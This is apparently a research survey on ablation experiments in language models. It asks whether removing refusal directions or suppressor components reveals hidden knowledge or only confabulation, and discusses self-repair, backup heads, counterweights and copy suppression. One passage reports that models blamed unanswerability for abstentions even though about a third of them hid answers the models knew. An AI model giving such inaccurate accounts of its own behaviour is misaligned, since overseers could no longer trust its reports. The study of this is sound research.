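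A non-significant result does not show that an ability is unchanged, because a test with a small sample may miss real damage. With a large sample, a test can detect differences too small to matter. In Hardy and Padó's study, removing selected features changed the log-likelihood of grammatical sentences with irregular word forms by only 0.016, well within the tolerance of 0.05. The result still failed because it differed significantly from the random control, even though the control had changed the log-likelihood of those sentences more. A better approach is to set a tolerance in advance and require the whole confidence interval to lie inside it. Researchers can also report the smallest effect they could reliably have detected. Bayat Makou and colleagues calculate that their main test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

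Researchers should directly test the difference between the candidate and control ablations, because a significant effect for the candidate and a non-significant one for the control do not show that the two effects differ. For example, in a second experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues, one model's circuits were 1.9 points more accurate on the token frequencies they came from. This advantage was significant under resampling but not under zero ablation. When the two methods were compared directly, however, the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.22).

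Researchers who test many components also need to correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without this correction, the analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For all 1,057 components of the smallest Llama-2 model, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.00005, which requires more than 21,000 random draws per component. If researchers instead use separate data to choose five candidates, the threshold is 0.01, and 99 random draws per candidate are enough.

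The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. Researchers rank m p-values from smallest to largest and find the highest rank k at which

p-value at rank k ≤ (k ÷ m) × 0.05

They accept that result and every result ranked above it, which keeps the expected share of false findings at or below 5% if the tests are independent. They can also shuffle the labels that mark which prompts forbid the correct answer, then repeat the entire search. If the best candidate from the shuffled labels often does as well as the best one from the real labels, the search is probably finding noise.

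Grading by people or language models can also introduce bias, because marking vague or misspelled answers takes judgment. Researchers should decide in advance which answers to accept, mix replies from the intact, ablated and control runs in random order, and hide which run each reply came from. Garbled text may still reveal the ablated replies, so someone else can first extract the short answer from each reply and show the grader only that name or place.

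### What each control excludes

| Control | Rival explanation it excludes | Explanation it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Matched random components | Any loss of this size and type releases the answer | The components matter for many tasks |
| Another task's circuit | Removing any important circuit releases the answer | The components also serve tasks not in the comparison |
| Never-learned referents | The model simply attempts more questions | The ablation opens an unusual route to real knowledge |
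| Unrelated abilities and fluency | The ablation causes broad damage | It damages an ability that nobody tested |
| Double dissociation | Withheld answers are just easier to disturb | The component acts indirectly, through other components |
| Restoring activity | A coding error or unintended change caused the effect | The restored activity also carries unrelated information |
| Varying the strength | The effect appears only under extreme intervention | General damage grows at the same rate |
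| New prompts and wordings | The effect depends on the original prompts | The effect is peculiar to one model |
| New models | The effect is peculiar to one model | Different models produce it in different ways |
| Paired tests and correction for multiple comparisons | Chance produced the difference | A flaw in the design biases every comparison |
| Blind grading | The grader's expectations affected the scores | The accepted answers were wrong or incomplete |

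## When removal produces more answers: recovered knowledge or invention

An ablation can pass the controls for damage and chance and still produce only invented answers. In most experiments on knowledge refusals so far, the answers that appear after an intervention look like guesses.

### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

In 2025, a team at Anthropic proposed a mechanism for these refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When the team asked the same thing as a chat question, the reply was an apology and a statement that the model could find no definitive record of an athlete with that name. The team built an attribution graph, a map of which features raised or lowered the activity of others on one prompt. Sports features promoted naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promoted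 an apology more strongly.

The "can't answer" features received input from features active on chat prompts in general, so the model seems to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this tendency. When the model was asked about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". On this account, recognising the name only switches off the refusal, and other parts of the model supply the sport.

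Most of the team's interventions fit this account. Boosting the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Inhibiting them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. The team concluded that it had found only part of the mechanism.

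A model can also recognise a name without being able to recall the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined to answer. Some of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were weakly active on the Karpathy question, and inhibiting them strongly enough produced a refusal. Boosting the same features on the Batson question produced an invented answer. Both interventions changed whether the model answered, but neither gave it new information.

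### Entity recognition in Gemma 2

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and prompted the models to complete facts about each one. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that this rule mislabels some entities, because a model can guess facts correctly or fail to retrieve facts it has learned.

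They then looked for sparse-autoencoder features that respond to one group and not the other, measured at the last token of the name:

separation score = share of unknown entities that activate the feature − share of known entities that activate it

A feature active on 90% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones would score 0.8. In the 2-billion-parameter model, scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. To find a feature that works for all four types of entity, the researchers chose the one whose lowest score across the types was highest. They excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens. The chosen feature responded to "Wilson Brown", a non-existent player, and to altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The same procedure with the subtraction reversed gave a known-entity feature.

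The researchers found these features in the base model, which has had no chat training, and tested them in the chat model. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost every time, while strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector. Adding a vector that large can disrupt a model whatever the vector's direction, so the researchers also steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength.

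They also removed the unknown-entity direction d from every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

new W = W − W dᵀ d

d is a row vector of length one. This applies the projection used in directional ablation to the weights, so no component can write along d on any prompt. Refusals fell sharply. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker patterns. The ten random features were a control for steering, so we can't tell from them how many refusals would remain after removing some other direction from the weights.

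Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals, not correct answers, but the way they labelled the entities gives indirect evidence about whether the new answers were correct. The base model had not been trained to decline questions, and it still got every fact about these entities wrong, so the chat model's answers after the removal are very likely inventions too. The removed direction controlled whether the model answered, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it was suppressing knowledge of these entities.

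The same direction can also block facts the model is able to recall. Strengthening it made Gemma decline a question about a well-known basketball player. It may do this partly by interfering with recall. Attention heads that extract facts normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to known names. If the direction is wrongly active for a player whose facts Gemma can recall, removing it might allow a correct answer. The 100 questions could rarely show this, because they covered only entities the model had failed on every time.

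A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, looked for a small set of familiarity features in the base model. It reports 106 features that were active for Michael Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but not for invented names. Removing them caused a drop of 1.8%, compared with an average of 7.0% for 535 random features. The effect per feature was about the same, so the shared features showed no special importance. However, boosting Jordan's own features on a sentence about Michael Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%. The base model does not decline to answer by default, so these results concern recall and guessing, not the recovery of answers it would otherwise refuse to give.

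### A model that attempts an answer by default

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found a different pattern in Qwen3-1.7B. The model was asked 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, and it got 235 right, got 402 wrong and declined 147. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the model's training cutoff, and nearly all began by mentioning that cutoff. The model declined none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, even though it got two-thirds of them wrong. Its refusals seem to depend more on a recent date in the question than on an unfamiliar name.

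Kazei looked for a refusal direction in three ways: training a linear classifier to tell upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, taking the direction of a sparse-autoencoder feature, and directly optimising a vector to make refusal openings more likely. The directions were 50° to 81° apart. Kazei subtracted each one once, at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the results for 30 questions the model had declined, with the size of the subtracted vector as a fraction of the average activation vector's length.

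| Direction subtracted | Refusals that became wrong answers, push of 0.3 | Push of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 53% | 77% |
| Autoencoder feature | 70% | 67% |
| Optimised vector | 77% | 77% |

The smaller push is better evidence. At that size, three random directions and one from a classifier trained on shuffled labels left at least 29 of the 30 refusals in place, whereas at the larger size, one of the random directions turned 16 refusals into wrong answers. At least 93% of a separate set of correct answers also stayed correct under the smaller push, so it did not work by damaging recall.

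Most of the new answers were confabulations: fluent, confident and wrong. With the classifier direction and the smaller push, the model still refused 12 of the 30 questions and answered 16 wrongly, leaving at most two correct answers in 18 attempts. It had been right on 28% of the questions about recent events that it answered rather than refused. Eighteen attempts are too few to establish a difference, but they give no sign that the refusals were suppressing correct answers.

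Kazei also pushed 30 wrong answers towards refusal. With the classifier direction and a push of 0.9, 97% of the replies began with a typical refusal word, but only 30% became full refusals. The others began with something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with "As", without changing its internal activity, produced refusals 37% of the time, and forcing "No" produced them 27% of the time. The direction therefore seems to affect the first word, and the model then continues from there as it normally would. This helps explain why such different directions had similar effects, since each only had to make the same few opening words more or less likely. Thirty questions per condition are too few to show that the methods are exactly equivalent.

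Kazei concludes that suppressing the refusal does not bring out hidden knowledge. The experiment supports this for the questions it used, but Qwen had probably never learned most of the answers, because the events happened after its training cutoff. The result would therefore have been much the same even if the suppressed direction could also block facts Qwen knew.

### Which behaviour is the default?

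According to Kazei, Qwen attempts an answer unless something triggers a refusal, while Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku decline unless they recognise the entity. If Qwen attempts answers by default, one would expect no single autoencoder feature to mark its wrong answers as a group, and none did. This is weak evidence, because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variance in Qwen's activity.

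Haiku fits the description well, since general chat features activated its "can't answer" features. It is less clear whether Gemma does. If familiar names mainly suppressed a default refusal, strengthening the known-entity feature should have removed many refusals, but it removed only a few. If unfamiliar names actively trigger refusals, that would also explain the large effect of removing the unknown-entity direction. In Kazei's own tests, small pushes against Gemma's refusal direction left at least 26 of 30 refusals in place, so Gemma's refusals are harder to remove than Qwen's.

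Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same choice in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the highest logit among tokens that begin an ordinary answer with the highest among tokens that begin an admission of not knowing:

margin = highest answer logit − highest abstention logit

The sign of this margin matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. Components that favoured answering acted in earlier layers than those that favoured abstaining, which were often too weak to change the outcome. On average, the margin still favoured answering for 27% of unanswerable questions. This pattern fits a model that prepares an answer first and then sometimes withholds it. But the questions were unanswerable for many reasons, such as a missing document or the lack of a definite answer, so the result may not apply to unfamiliar names.

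Whether a model declines by default may depend mainly on how developers train it to refuse. Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly, while Qwen refused only about a third. These models differ in much more than refusal training, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

### Refusals that do hide an answer

Whether a model knows a fact and whether it declines to give it are separate matters, which gives four possible cases:

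| | Model learned the fact | Model never learned the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal inactive | Correct answer | Invention, as with Karpathy's paper |
| Refusal active | Removal should release the correct answer | Removal produces an invention |

The experiments on Gemma and Qwen mostly tested refusals about facts the models had never learned. So did Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. They replaced the real entities in ordinary questions with fictional ones, then used the average difference in Qwen3-4B's activity between the two versions to find a direction. Subtracting this direction in some middle layers made the model decline fewer questions about fictional entities, while random vectors had no effect. The researchers did not score the answers for correctness, but a fictional novel has no real author for the model to recall. The directions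 for unfamiliar entities, ambiguous questions and harmful requests each also affected refusals of the other kinds, so each may partly control refusal in general.

Some refusals do hide real answers. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) collected questions on which models chose "Unknown" when the prompt offered that option. With the option removed, the models were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. If a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly, the share k that it knows follows from

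k + (1 − k) ÷ 2 = 0.66

so k is about 0.32, and roughly a third of these abstentions hid a known answer. The models did not report this when asked. They attributed at least 94.6% of their abstentions to the questions being unanswerable. The experiment changed the prompt instead of ablating a component, but it suggests a good test set for ablation. If removing a refusal direction released hidden knowledge, accuracy on such questions should rise well above chance even with the "Unknown" option still in the prompt.

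How often a model invents an answer also depends on the kind of fact requested. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models with questions about invented subjects, covering 15 relations. The models invented answers more often for relations in which a single linear formula predicts the answer's representation well from the subject's, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. Researchers comparing withheld and invented referents should therefore ask about the same relations for both.

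### Uncertainty and recall in the same components

A component that controls refusals is easier to test if it plays no part in recall. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined whether uncertainty and recall depend on the same parts of a model. They studied eight Llama and Gemma models on five datasets. For each model, they trained a probe on the last layer's activity to predict how likely the model was to answer correctly. They then set whole attention or MLP layers to zero and compared the resulting changes in the model's accuracy and the probe's estimate.

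Layers that mattered for accuracy usually mattered for the probe as well. When Teplica and colleagues removed one layer at a time, the changes in accuracy and in the probe matched better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, although in the median case the probe's changes explained only a third of the variance in accuracy. The match was closer when they blanked out the words of a question and then restored the model's normal activity at one location at a time. Most of the locations that restored the answer also restored the probe's confidence. They conclude that the two sets of components are "largely, albeit not entirely, the same".

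Refusals may still have a separate direction. A layer contains thousands of directions, and removing the whole layer would remove a refusal direction along with everything the layer contributes to recall. The probe also measures confidence, not refusal. Kazei's interventions changed whether Qwen declined while leaving most correct answers intact, which would be hard to explain if refusal and recall were inseparable. But the overlap makes whole layers a poor choice for these tests. Removing one might weaken a refusal but also prevent recall of the answer, which would look like evidence that the model never knew it.

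General damage may make a model look more confident, and possibly attempt more questions, even though it has lost knowledge. Teplica and colleagues found that severe damage sometimes raised the probe's estimate without making the model more accurate, so they used the absolute size of the change in the estimate.

### When the correct answer returns but nothing was suppressing it

Ablation restored correct answers in Minerva-7B, a chat model trained largely on Italian and English text. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) contradicted each of 25 facts in five ways, making 125 prompts. The model answered 29 of them incorrectly. Eighteen of these errors came from prompts that took the falsehood for granted, such as a question about how many people live in "London, capital of France". Each of the other four ways produced between one and four errors.

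The researchers then checked whether the correct name was still present inside the model by converting the activity in the later layers into scores for every word in the vocabulary. In 25 of the 29 errors, which they called suppressed, the correct name was among the ten highest-scoring words. For each of these, they projected out the direction of the false name at every token position in layers 19 to 29 and had the model answer again. They repeated this with three other directions as controls.

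| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Outputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| False name | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Random direction | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Unrelated word | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Correct name | 0 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

Two people graded the answers for the false name and the random direction without knowing which condition each answer came from. For the other two controls, the researchers relied on text matching. The difference between 11 corrections and none is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001), although removing the false name also made three answers worse. The correct-name control is weaker than it looks because it could hardly have produced a correction. When Davide and Collovà removed the correct name's direction on 116 prompts the model had answered correctly, the name still appeared in only 17 answers. The control does show that changing many outputs is not enough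 to produce corrections.

The model clearly had the correct answers available, so this is recovered knowledge rather than invention. The result is weaker evidence that anything was suppressing those answers, because the researchers removed the direction of a competing answer. Suppose "London" has a logit of 10, "Paris" 9 and "Madrid" 4. Lowering "London" to 3 makes "Paris" the top answer, even though nothing was suppressing "Paris". If the ablation had removed a suppressor acting on "Paris", the logit for "Paris" should also have risen relative to the logit for "Madrid".

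The ablation may also have acted much like editing the false name out of the question. It covered every token position, including those of the false name, so from layer 19 onwards the name's usual direction was no longer available to later tokens. Minerva answered all 20 control questions with true premises correctly, and it usually gave the right answer when a prompt stated the falsehood in other ways, so weakening the false name's influence could plausibly have restored the answer the model would have given without it.

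The false name's direction still helped cause the error, so it is a suppressor in the broad sense. But a circuit whose role is to hold back a fact would be a different finding, with different consequences for anyone auditing the model. To distinguish them, researchers could check whether the correct name gains on names like "Madrid". They could also plant false claims about invented countries, which have no correct capital for the model to recover, and measure how often the ablation produces a confident new answer. The existing result also covers a narrow set of prompts, since 18 of the 25 cases came from prompts that took the falsehood for granted, and Davide and Collovà limit their causal claim to falsehoods of that kind.

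## When removal changes little: backups and compensation

In Minerva, removing one direction brought back correct answers, although possibly nothing was suppressing them. A researcher can also remove a real suppressor and see no change, because other components still keep the answer from appearing. A null result therefore shows that the model can withhold the answer without that component, but the component may still have suppressed the answer before its removal.

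### Two suppressors of the same answer

As a made-up example, suppose "California" would have a logit of 10 without any suppression, and a refusal has a logit of 8. Two components, X and Y, can each subtract 4 from the "California" logit, which is enough to make the model refuse. In a redundant pair, each subtracts 4 regardless of what the other does. In a backup pair, X subtracts 4, and Y subtracts 4 only if X is missing.

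| | "California", redundant pair | "California", backup pair |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2 | 6 |
| X removed | 6 | 6 |
| Y removed | 6 | 6 |
| Both removed | 10 | 10 |

With either pair, the model refuses after each single ablation and says "California" only after both. A researcher who counts answers would therefore find no suppressor. Recording the logit exposes the redundant pair, because each removal adds 4. It reveals nothing about the backup pair, where only joint ablation has any effect. The difference between the two pairs is their interaction:

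interaction = effect of removing both − (effect of removing X + effect of removing Y)

This is 8 − (4 + 4) = 0 for the redundant pair and 4 − (0 + 0) = 4 for the backup pair.

Llama-2's suppression of forbidden words is probably quite redundant. About 15 components produced 80% of a thousandfold fall in the odds of the forbidden word. If their effects add up on a log scale, removing an average one would raise those odds by only about 45%, which would rarely change the answer. Ablating the components together avoids this problem but does more general damage to the model.

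### How researchers discovered self-repair

Researchers first noticed backups among components that promote an answer. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences that introduce Mary and John, mention John again and stop where "Mary" should come next. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with averages, other heads, which they called backup name movers, started to copy the name.

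In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backups matter. Removing the three name movers reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. This is self-repair, in which a behaviour partly survives ablation because the contributions of other components change.

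In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in factual recall. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of whole layers at the last token with activity from other prompts. Without compensation, removing a layer should lower the answer's logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, and by more if later layers rely on it. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. In the examples they examined closely, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it by less. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot explain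 the result.

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads in several families of models on ordinary training text. They measured

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For a suppressor, the signs are reversed. If a head lowers the logit by 2 and removing it raises the logit by only 0.5, the self-repair is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and the answer may stay hidden.

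Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and the correct token's logit rose after the removal of a head that had promoted it. Rushing and Nanda identified several causes, one of which involves no other head or neuron. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the vector, so the normalisation scales up whatever remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the scale rises by 2%:

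change in logit = 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

The rescaling alone made up for 0.29 of the 0.5. This effect offset about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, by a measure that Rushing and Nanda describe as only a rough guide.

Another reason removing a head can change little is that later components stop opposing it. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Copy suppression, in which a head lowers the score of a word the model is already predicting, can cause self-repair in the same way.

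Rushing and Nanda also suggest, more speculatively, that each layer may improve on a running guess at the next token. A later head would then do what an earlier head had left undone. Consistent with this, the backup name movers also copy names in some ordinary text without any ablation. But heads that continue repeated sequences do not seem to be backed up this way. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

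### Searching for backups with conditional co-ablation

Testing every pair of Llama-2's components for a backup would take more than 500,000 joint ablations. Gong and colleagues avoid this by starting from a component or set that researchers already suspect. They remove it, then look for components whose own removal now matters more than before:

score of Y = size of Y's effect with X removed − size of Y's effect in the intact model

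Y scores 4 − 0 = 4 logits in the backup pair and 4 − 4 = 0 in the redundant pair. Gong and colleagues instead measure the change in the model's scores for the whole vocabulary, giving more weight to likely tokens, so the search does not require the correct answer. With one known suppressor in Llama-2, the search would take about 2,100 evaluations of each prompt.

Comparing the two states is essential. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a completely inactive backup can match an irrelevant component in activity, gradient and lack of effect when removed, so no ranking based on those measurements could tell them apart.

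Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name movers in GPT-2 small, where the eight backups were already known. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The result depended on removing the right heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal did similar damage at a similar depth. Removing the 16 best matches instead of the name movers reduced the figure to 40%, no better than chance.

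A high score does not prove that a component compensates for the loss. Gong and colleagues tested the eight top-ranked heads by removing the name movers while holding those eight at their normal outputs, so that they could not react. The correct name's lead fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were held instead. The same test would distinguish the backup pair from the redundant pair. With X removed and Y held at its normal output, the logit for "California" would rise to 10 in the backup pair, where Y normally outputs zero, but stay at 6 in the redundant pair, where Y already subtracts 4.

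The evidence from other cases is weaker. The scores agreed with an independent measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In all eight other models, the method chose better heads than random selection for completing a circuit that continues repeated sequences, but it beat simply choosing the next-strongest heads of the same kind in only five.

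When researchers apply the method to withheld answers, they still have to check that removing the backup raises the correct answer relative to similar answers, because the score measures only the size of an effect, not its direction. They also need a first suppressor to remove, and in a backup pair, ablating one component at a time won't reveal one. They could identify X by inserting its activity into a run where the model normally answers, and then find Y by searching with X removed.

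A positive control would make a null result more informative. Researchers could run the whole procedure on prompts that forbid a word, where they know that suppression occurs. If the procedure cannot restore a forbidden word such as "California", its failure to produce an answer about an unfamiliar athlete is little evidence that the model wasn't suppressing one.

### Treating an ablation as a dose

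Ahmad and colleagues argue that many apparent backups are counterweights. A counterweight already opposes another component in the intact model, and opposes it less when that component's signal weakens. The word "backup" suggests a component that is idle until something else fails. An ordinary ablation cannot easily distinguish the two, because it compares the model only with and without the component. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps.

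The researchers asked four chat models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether short statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. They kept the pairs in which a model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured the verdict by how far the logits for the correct word, such as "True", exceeded those for the wrong one. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for most of the verdict, and the researchers call these neurons the core.

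The dose expresses any replacement value v for a core neuron relative to the neuron's normal activity on the two prompts. If the activity is a on the prompt being tested and a′ on its partner, then

m = (a + a′) ÷ 2

Δ = a′ − a

λ(v) = 2(m − v) ÷ Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its normal activity, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's activity. A dose of 0 puts it at the midpoint between the two, where it carries no information about which statement the model is judging. Other doses between −1 and 1 also keep the neuron between these two natural activities.

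Suppose the activity is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. For the true statement, m = 3 and Δ = −2. Setting the neuron to zero gives

λ(0) = 2(3 − 0) ÷ (−2) = −3

Zero ablation was supposed to remove the signal, but it has pushed the neuron well past the value for a false statement. The other common methods land elsewhere:

| Replacement | Value inserted | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
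|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of a reference set | 3.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Activity from another true statement | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −3 | 3 |

On the false statement, zero ablation exaggerates the original signal because it moves the activity from 2 to 0, further from 4. Mean ablation is close to neutral here, but it can be far from neutral when the two activities are similar. If they were 3.1 and 2.9, the same mean of 3.2 would give a dose of 2 on the true statement. In the experiments, some doses from mean ablation were as large as 5.1. Resampling depends on the prompt drawn, so it may leave the signal almost intact in one run and reverse it in another.

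### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much other components contributed to the verdict at each dose. They set the core to the chosen dose on both prompts, replaced one later component's activity with its activity on the partner prompt, and recorded how far the verdict's margin fell. A positive contribution, E, supports the correct verdict, and a negative one opposes it. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

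E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the component contributes when the core is neutral. The slope, γ, is how strongly the component is coupled to the core. A component is a counterweight if its slope is negative and a relay, which passes on the core's signal, if its slope is positive.

For one Mistral neuron, the fitted line was approximately E(λ) = −0.39 − 0.40λ. The neuron reduced the correct verdict's margin by 0.79 in the intact model (λ = 1), by 0.39 with the core neutral (λ = 0), and by almost nothing with the core fully reversed (λ = −1). On this account, the neuron's coupling never changed, and it opposed the verdict less because there was less signal to oppose. Someone who saw only the state after an ablation might instead conclude that the neuron had reacted to the damage.

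Of the 81 directions that could receive the core's signal, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero after correction for multiple tests. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The other 13 directions are unresolved because the tests could have missed a weak coupling. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions for their effect on words about truth and falsity. The largest counterweights also appeared in the base models, so instruction tuning did not create them.

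The researchers fitted the lines to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them on new runs at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the contributions change gradually, but weaker evidence that they follow a straight line. The new doses lay between ones already measured, and a gentle curve or simple interpolation between neighbouring points predicted the contributions better. The lines stopped fitting well beyond full reversal, so they are a poor guide to the effect of zero ablation when it amounts to a dose of −3.

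Ahmad and colleagues also varied two of the name movers in GPT-2 small and measured ten later heads. Seven of the ten responded linearly, all as counterweights, including five of the heads that earlier work had labelled backups. The strongest counterweight by far was a head that normally lowers the correct name's score, so much of the apparent repair was this head suppressing that name less.

### Recruited, or coupled all along?

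A component can even contribute nothing in the intact model and still have had the same coupling all along. In the backup pair, let λ be the strength of X's signal, from 1 in the intact model to 0 after X's removal. Y might take 4 − 4λ off the logit for "California", or it might be a switch that comes on only when X's signal falls below half strength:

| Strength of X's signal | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
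| Taken off by Y, constant coupling | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Taken off by Y, switch | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Completely removing X gives the same result whether the model recruited Y as a second suppressor or Y was coupled to X from the start. Only ablating X at an intermediate strength distinguishes the two explanations. In either case, researchers have to remove both X and Y to release the answer, so searching for backups is useful.

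Counterweights can also make ordinary recall look like suppression. Suppose one component promotes "California" and a counterweight partly cancels that support. The counterweight makes a negative contribution, and removing it raises the answer's score, as with a suppressor. But it may have the same effect on every answer the model supports, including those it gives freely. Comparing withheld and known referents can reveal this, because a counterweight of this kind should oppose known answers at least as strongly. Removing the promoting component also reduces the counterweight's opposition, so the answer loses less support than expected and the promoting component looks less important than it was.

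Ahmad and colleagues disagree with Rushing and Nanda about how many explanations self-repair needs. They argue that a constant coupling is enough, and that much of the apparent noise arises because ordinary ablations change the signal by a different amount on every prompt. The two accounts overlap, since a neuron that subtracts 0.7 for every 1 a head adds is already a counterweight. They differ more on normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in three prominent neurons, compared with roughly 30% in the earlier study. But the interventions were different. Ahmad and colleagues swapped in the partner's signal, which need not shrink the residual stream, whereas Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with unrelated activity, which usually does. Ahmad and colleagues accept that experiments that delete a component still need to control for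 rescaling.

The evidence for a single explanation is also narrow. Apart from the test on GPT-2, it comes from one task, with the verdict read at one answer position, and from components chosen because their weights were easy to interpret. Rushing and Nanda studied ordinary text, which has no matching partner prompt for calculating a dose. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that counterweights might also explain why refusals partly survive ablation, but they did not test this. They also do not rule out components that have no coupling in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation. A researcher who has compared only the intact and ablated models can report that a second component suppresses the answer more after the first is removed, but cannot conclude that the model recruited it.

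## Tracing how a component suppresses an answer

An ablation can show that an attention head lowers the logit for "Mary" without showing what makes it do so. The head might respond to names, to correct answers or to repeated words, and each possibility implies different behaviour on other prompts. To explain the suppression, researchers need to establish what triggers the component, what it reads and what it writes, then test the explanation on new kinds of prompts. The most thorough attempt concerns head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, known as L10H7.

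### One head, several labels

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues found L10H7 in 2022 while studying the sentences about Mary and John. GPT-2 small preferred the correct name in 99.3% of them. The preference grew stronger when the researchers replaced the direct contribution of L10H7, or of L11H10, a head in the next layer, with its contribution on sentences about other people. Both heads attended to names and lowered the logits of the names they attended to. The researchers called them negative name movers and guessed that they "hedge", which would reduce the loss from confident mistakes.

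On this task alone, the natural description is that L10H7 suppresses the right name, but other tasks suggested other descriptions. Earlier work on repeated sequences of random tokens had found heads that lower the logit of the token that would continue the repetition. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of them. L10H7 and L11H10 did more than any other heads to favour the true answer, by lowering the logit of the false one. L10H7 therefore seemed to oppose correct answers in one task and support them in another.

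### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, proposed a mechanism that fits all these results, and tested it further in the final version of the paper (2024). Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should end with "war":

1. Earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text, in this case "love".
2. L10H7 attends from "and" back to the earlier "love".
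3. The head lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

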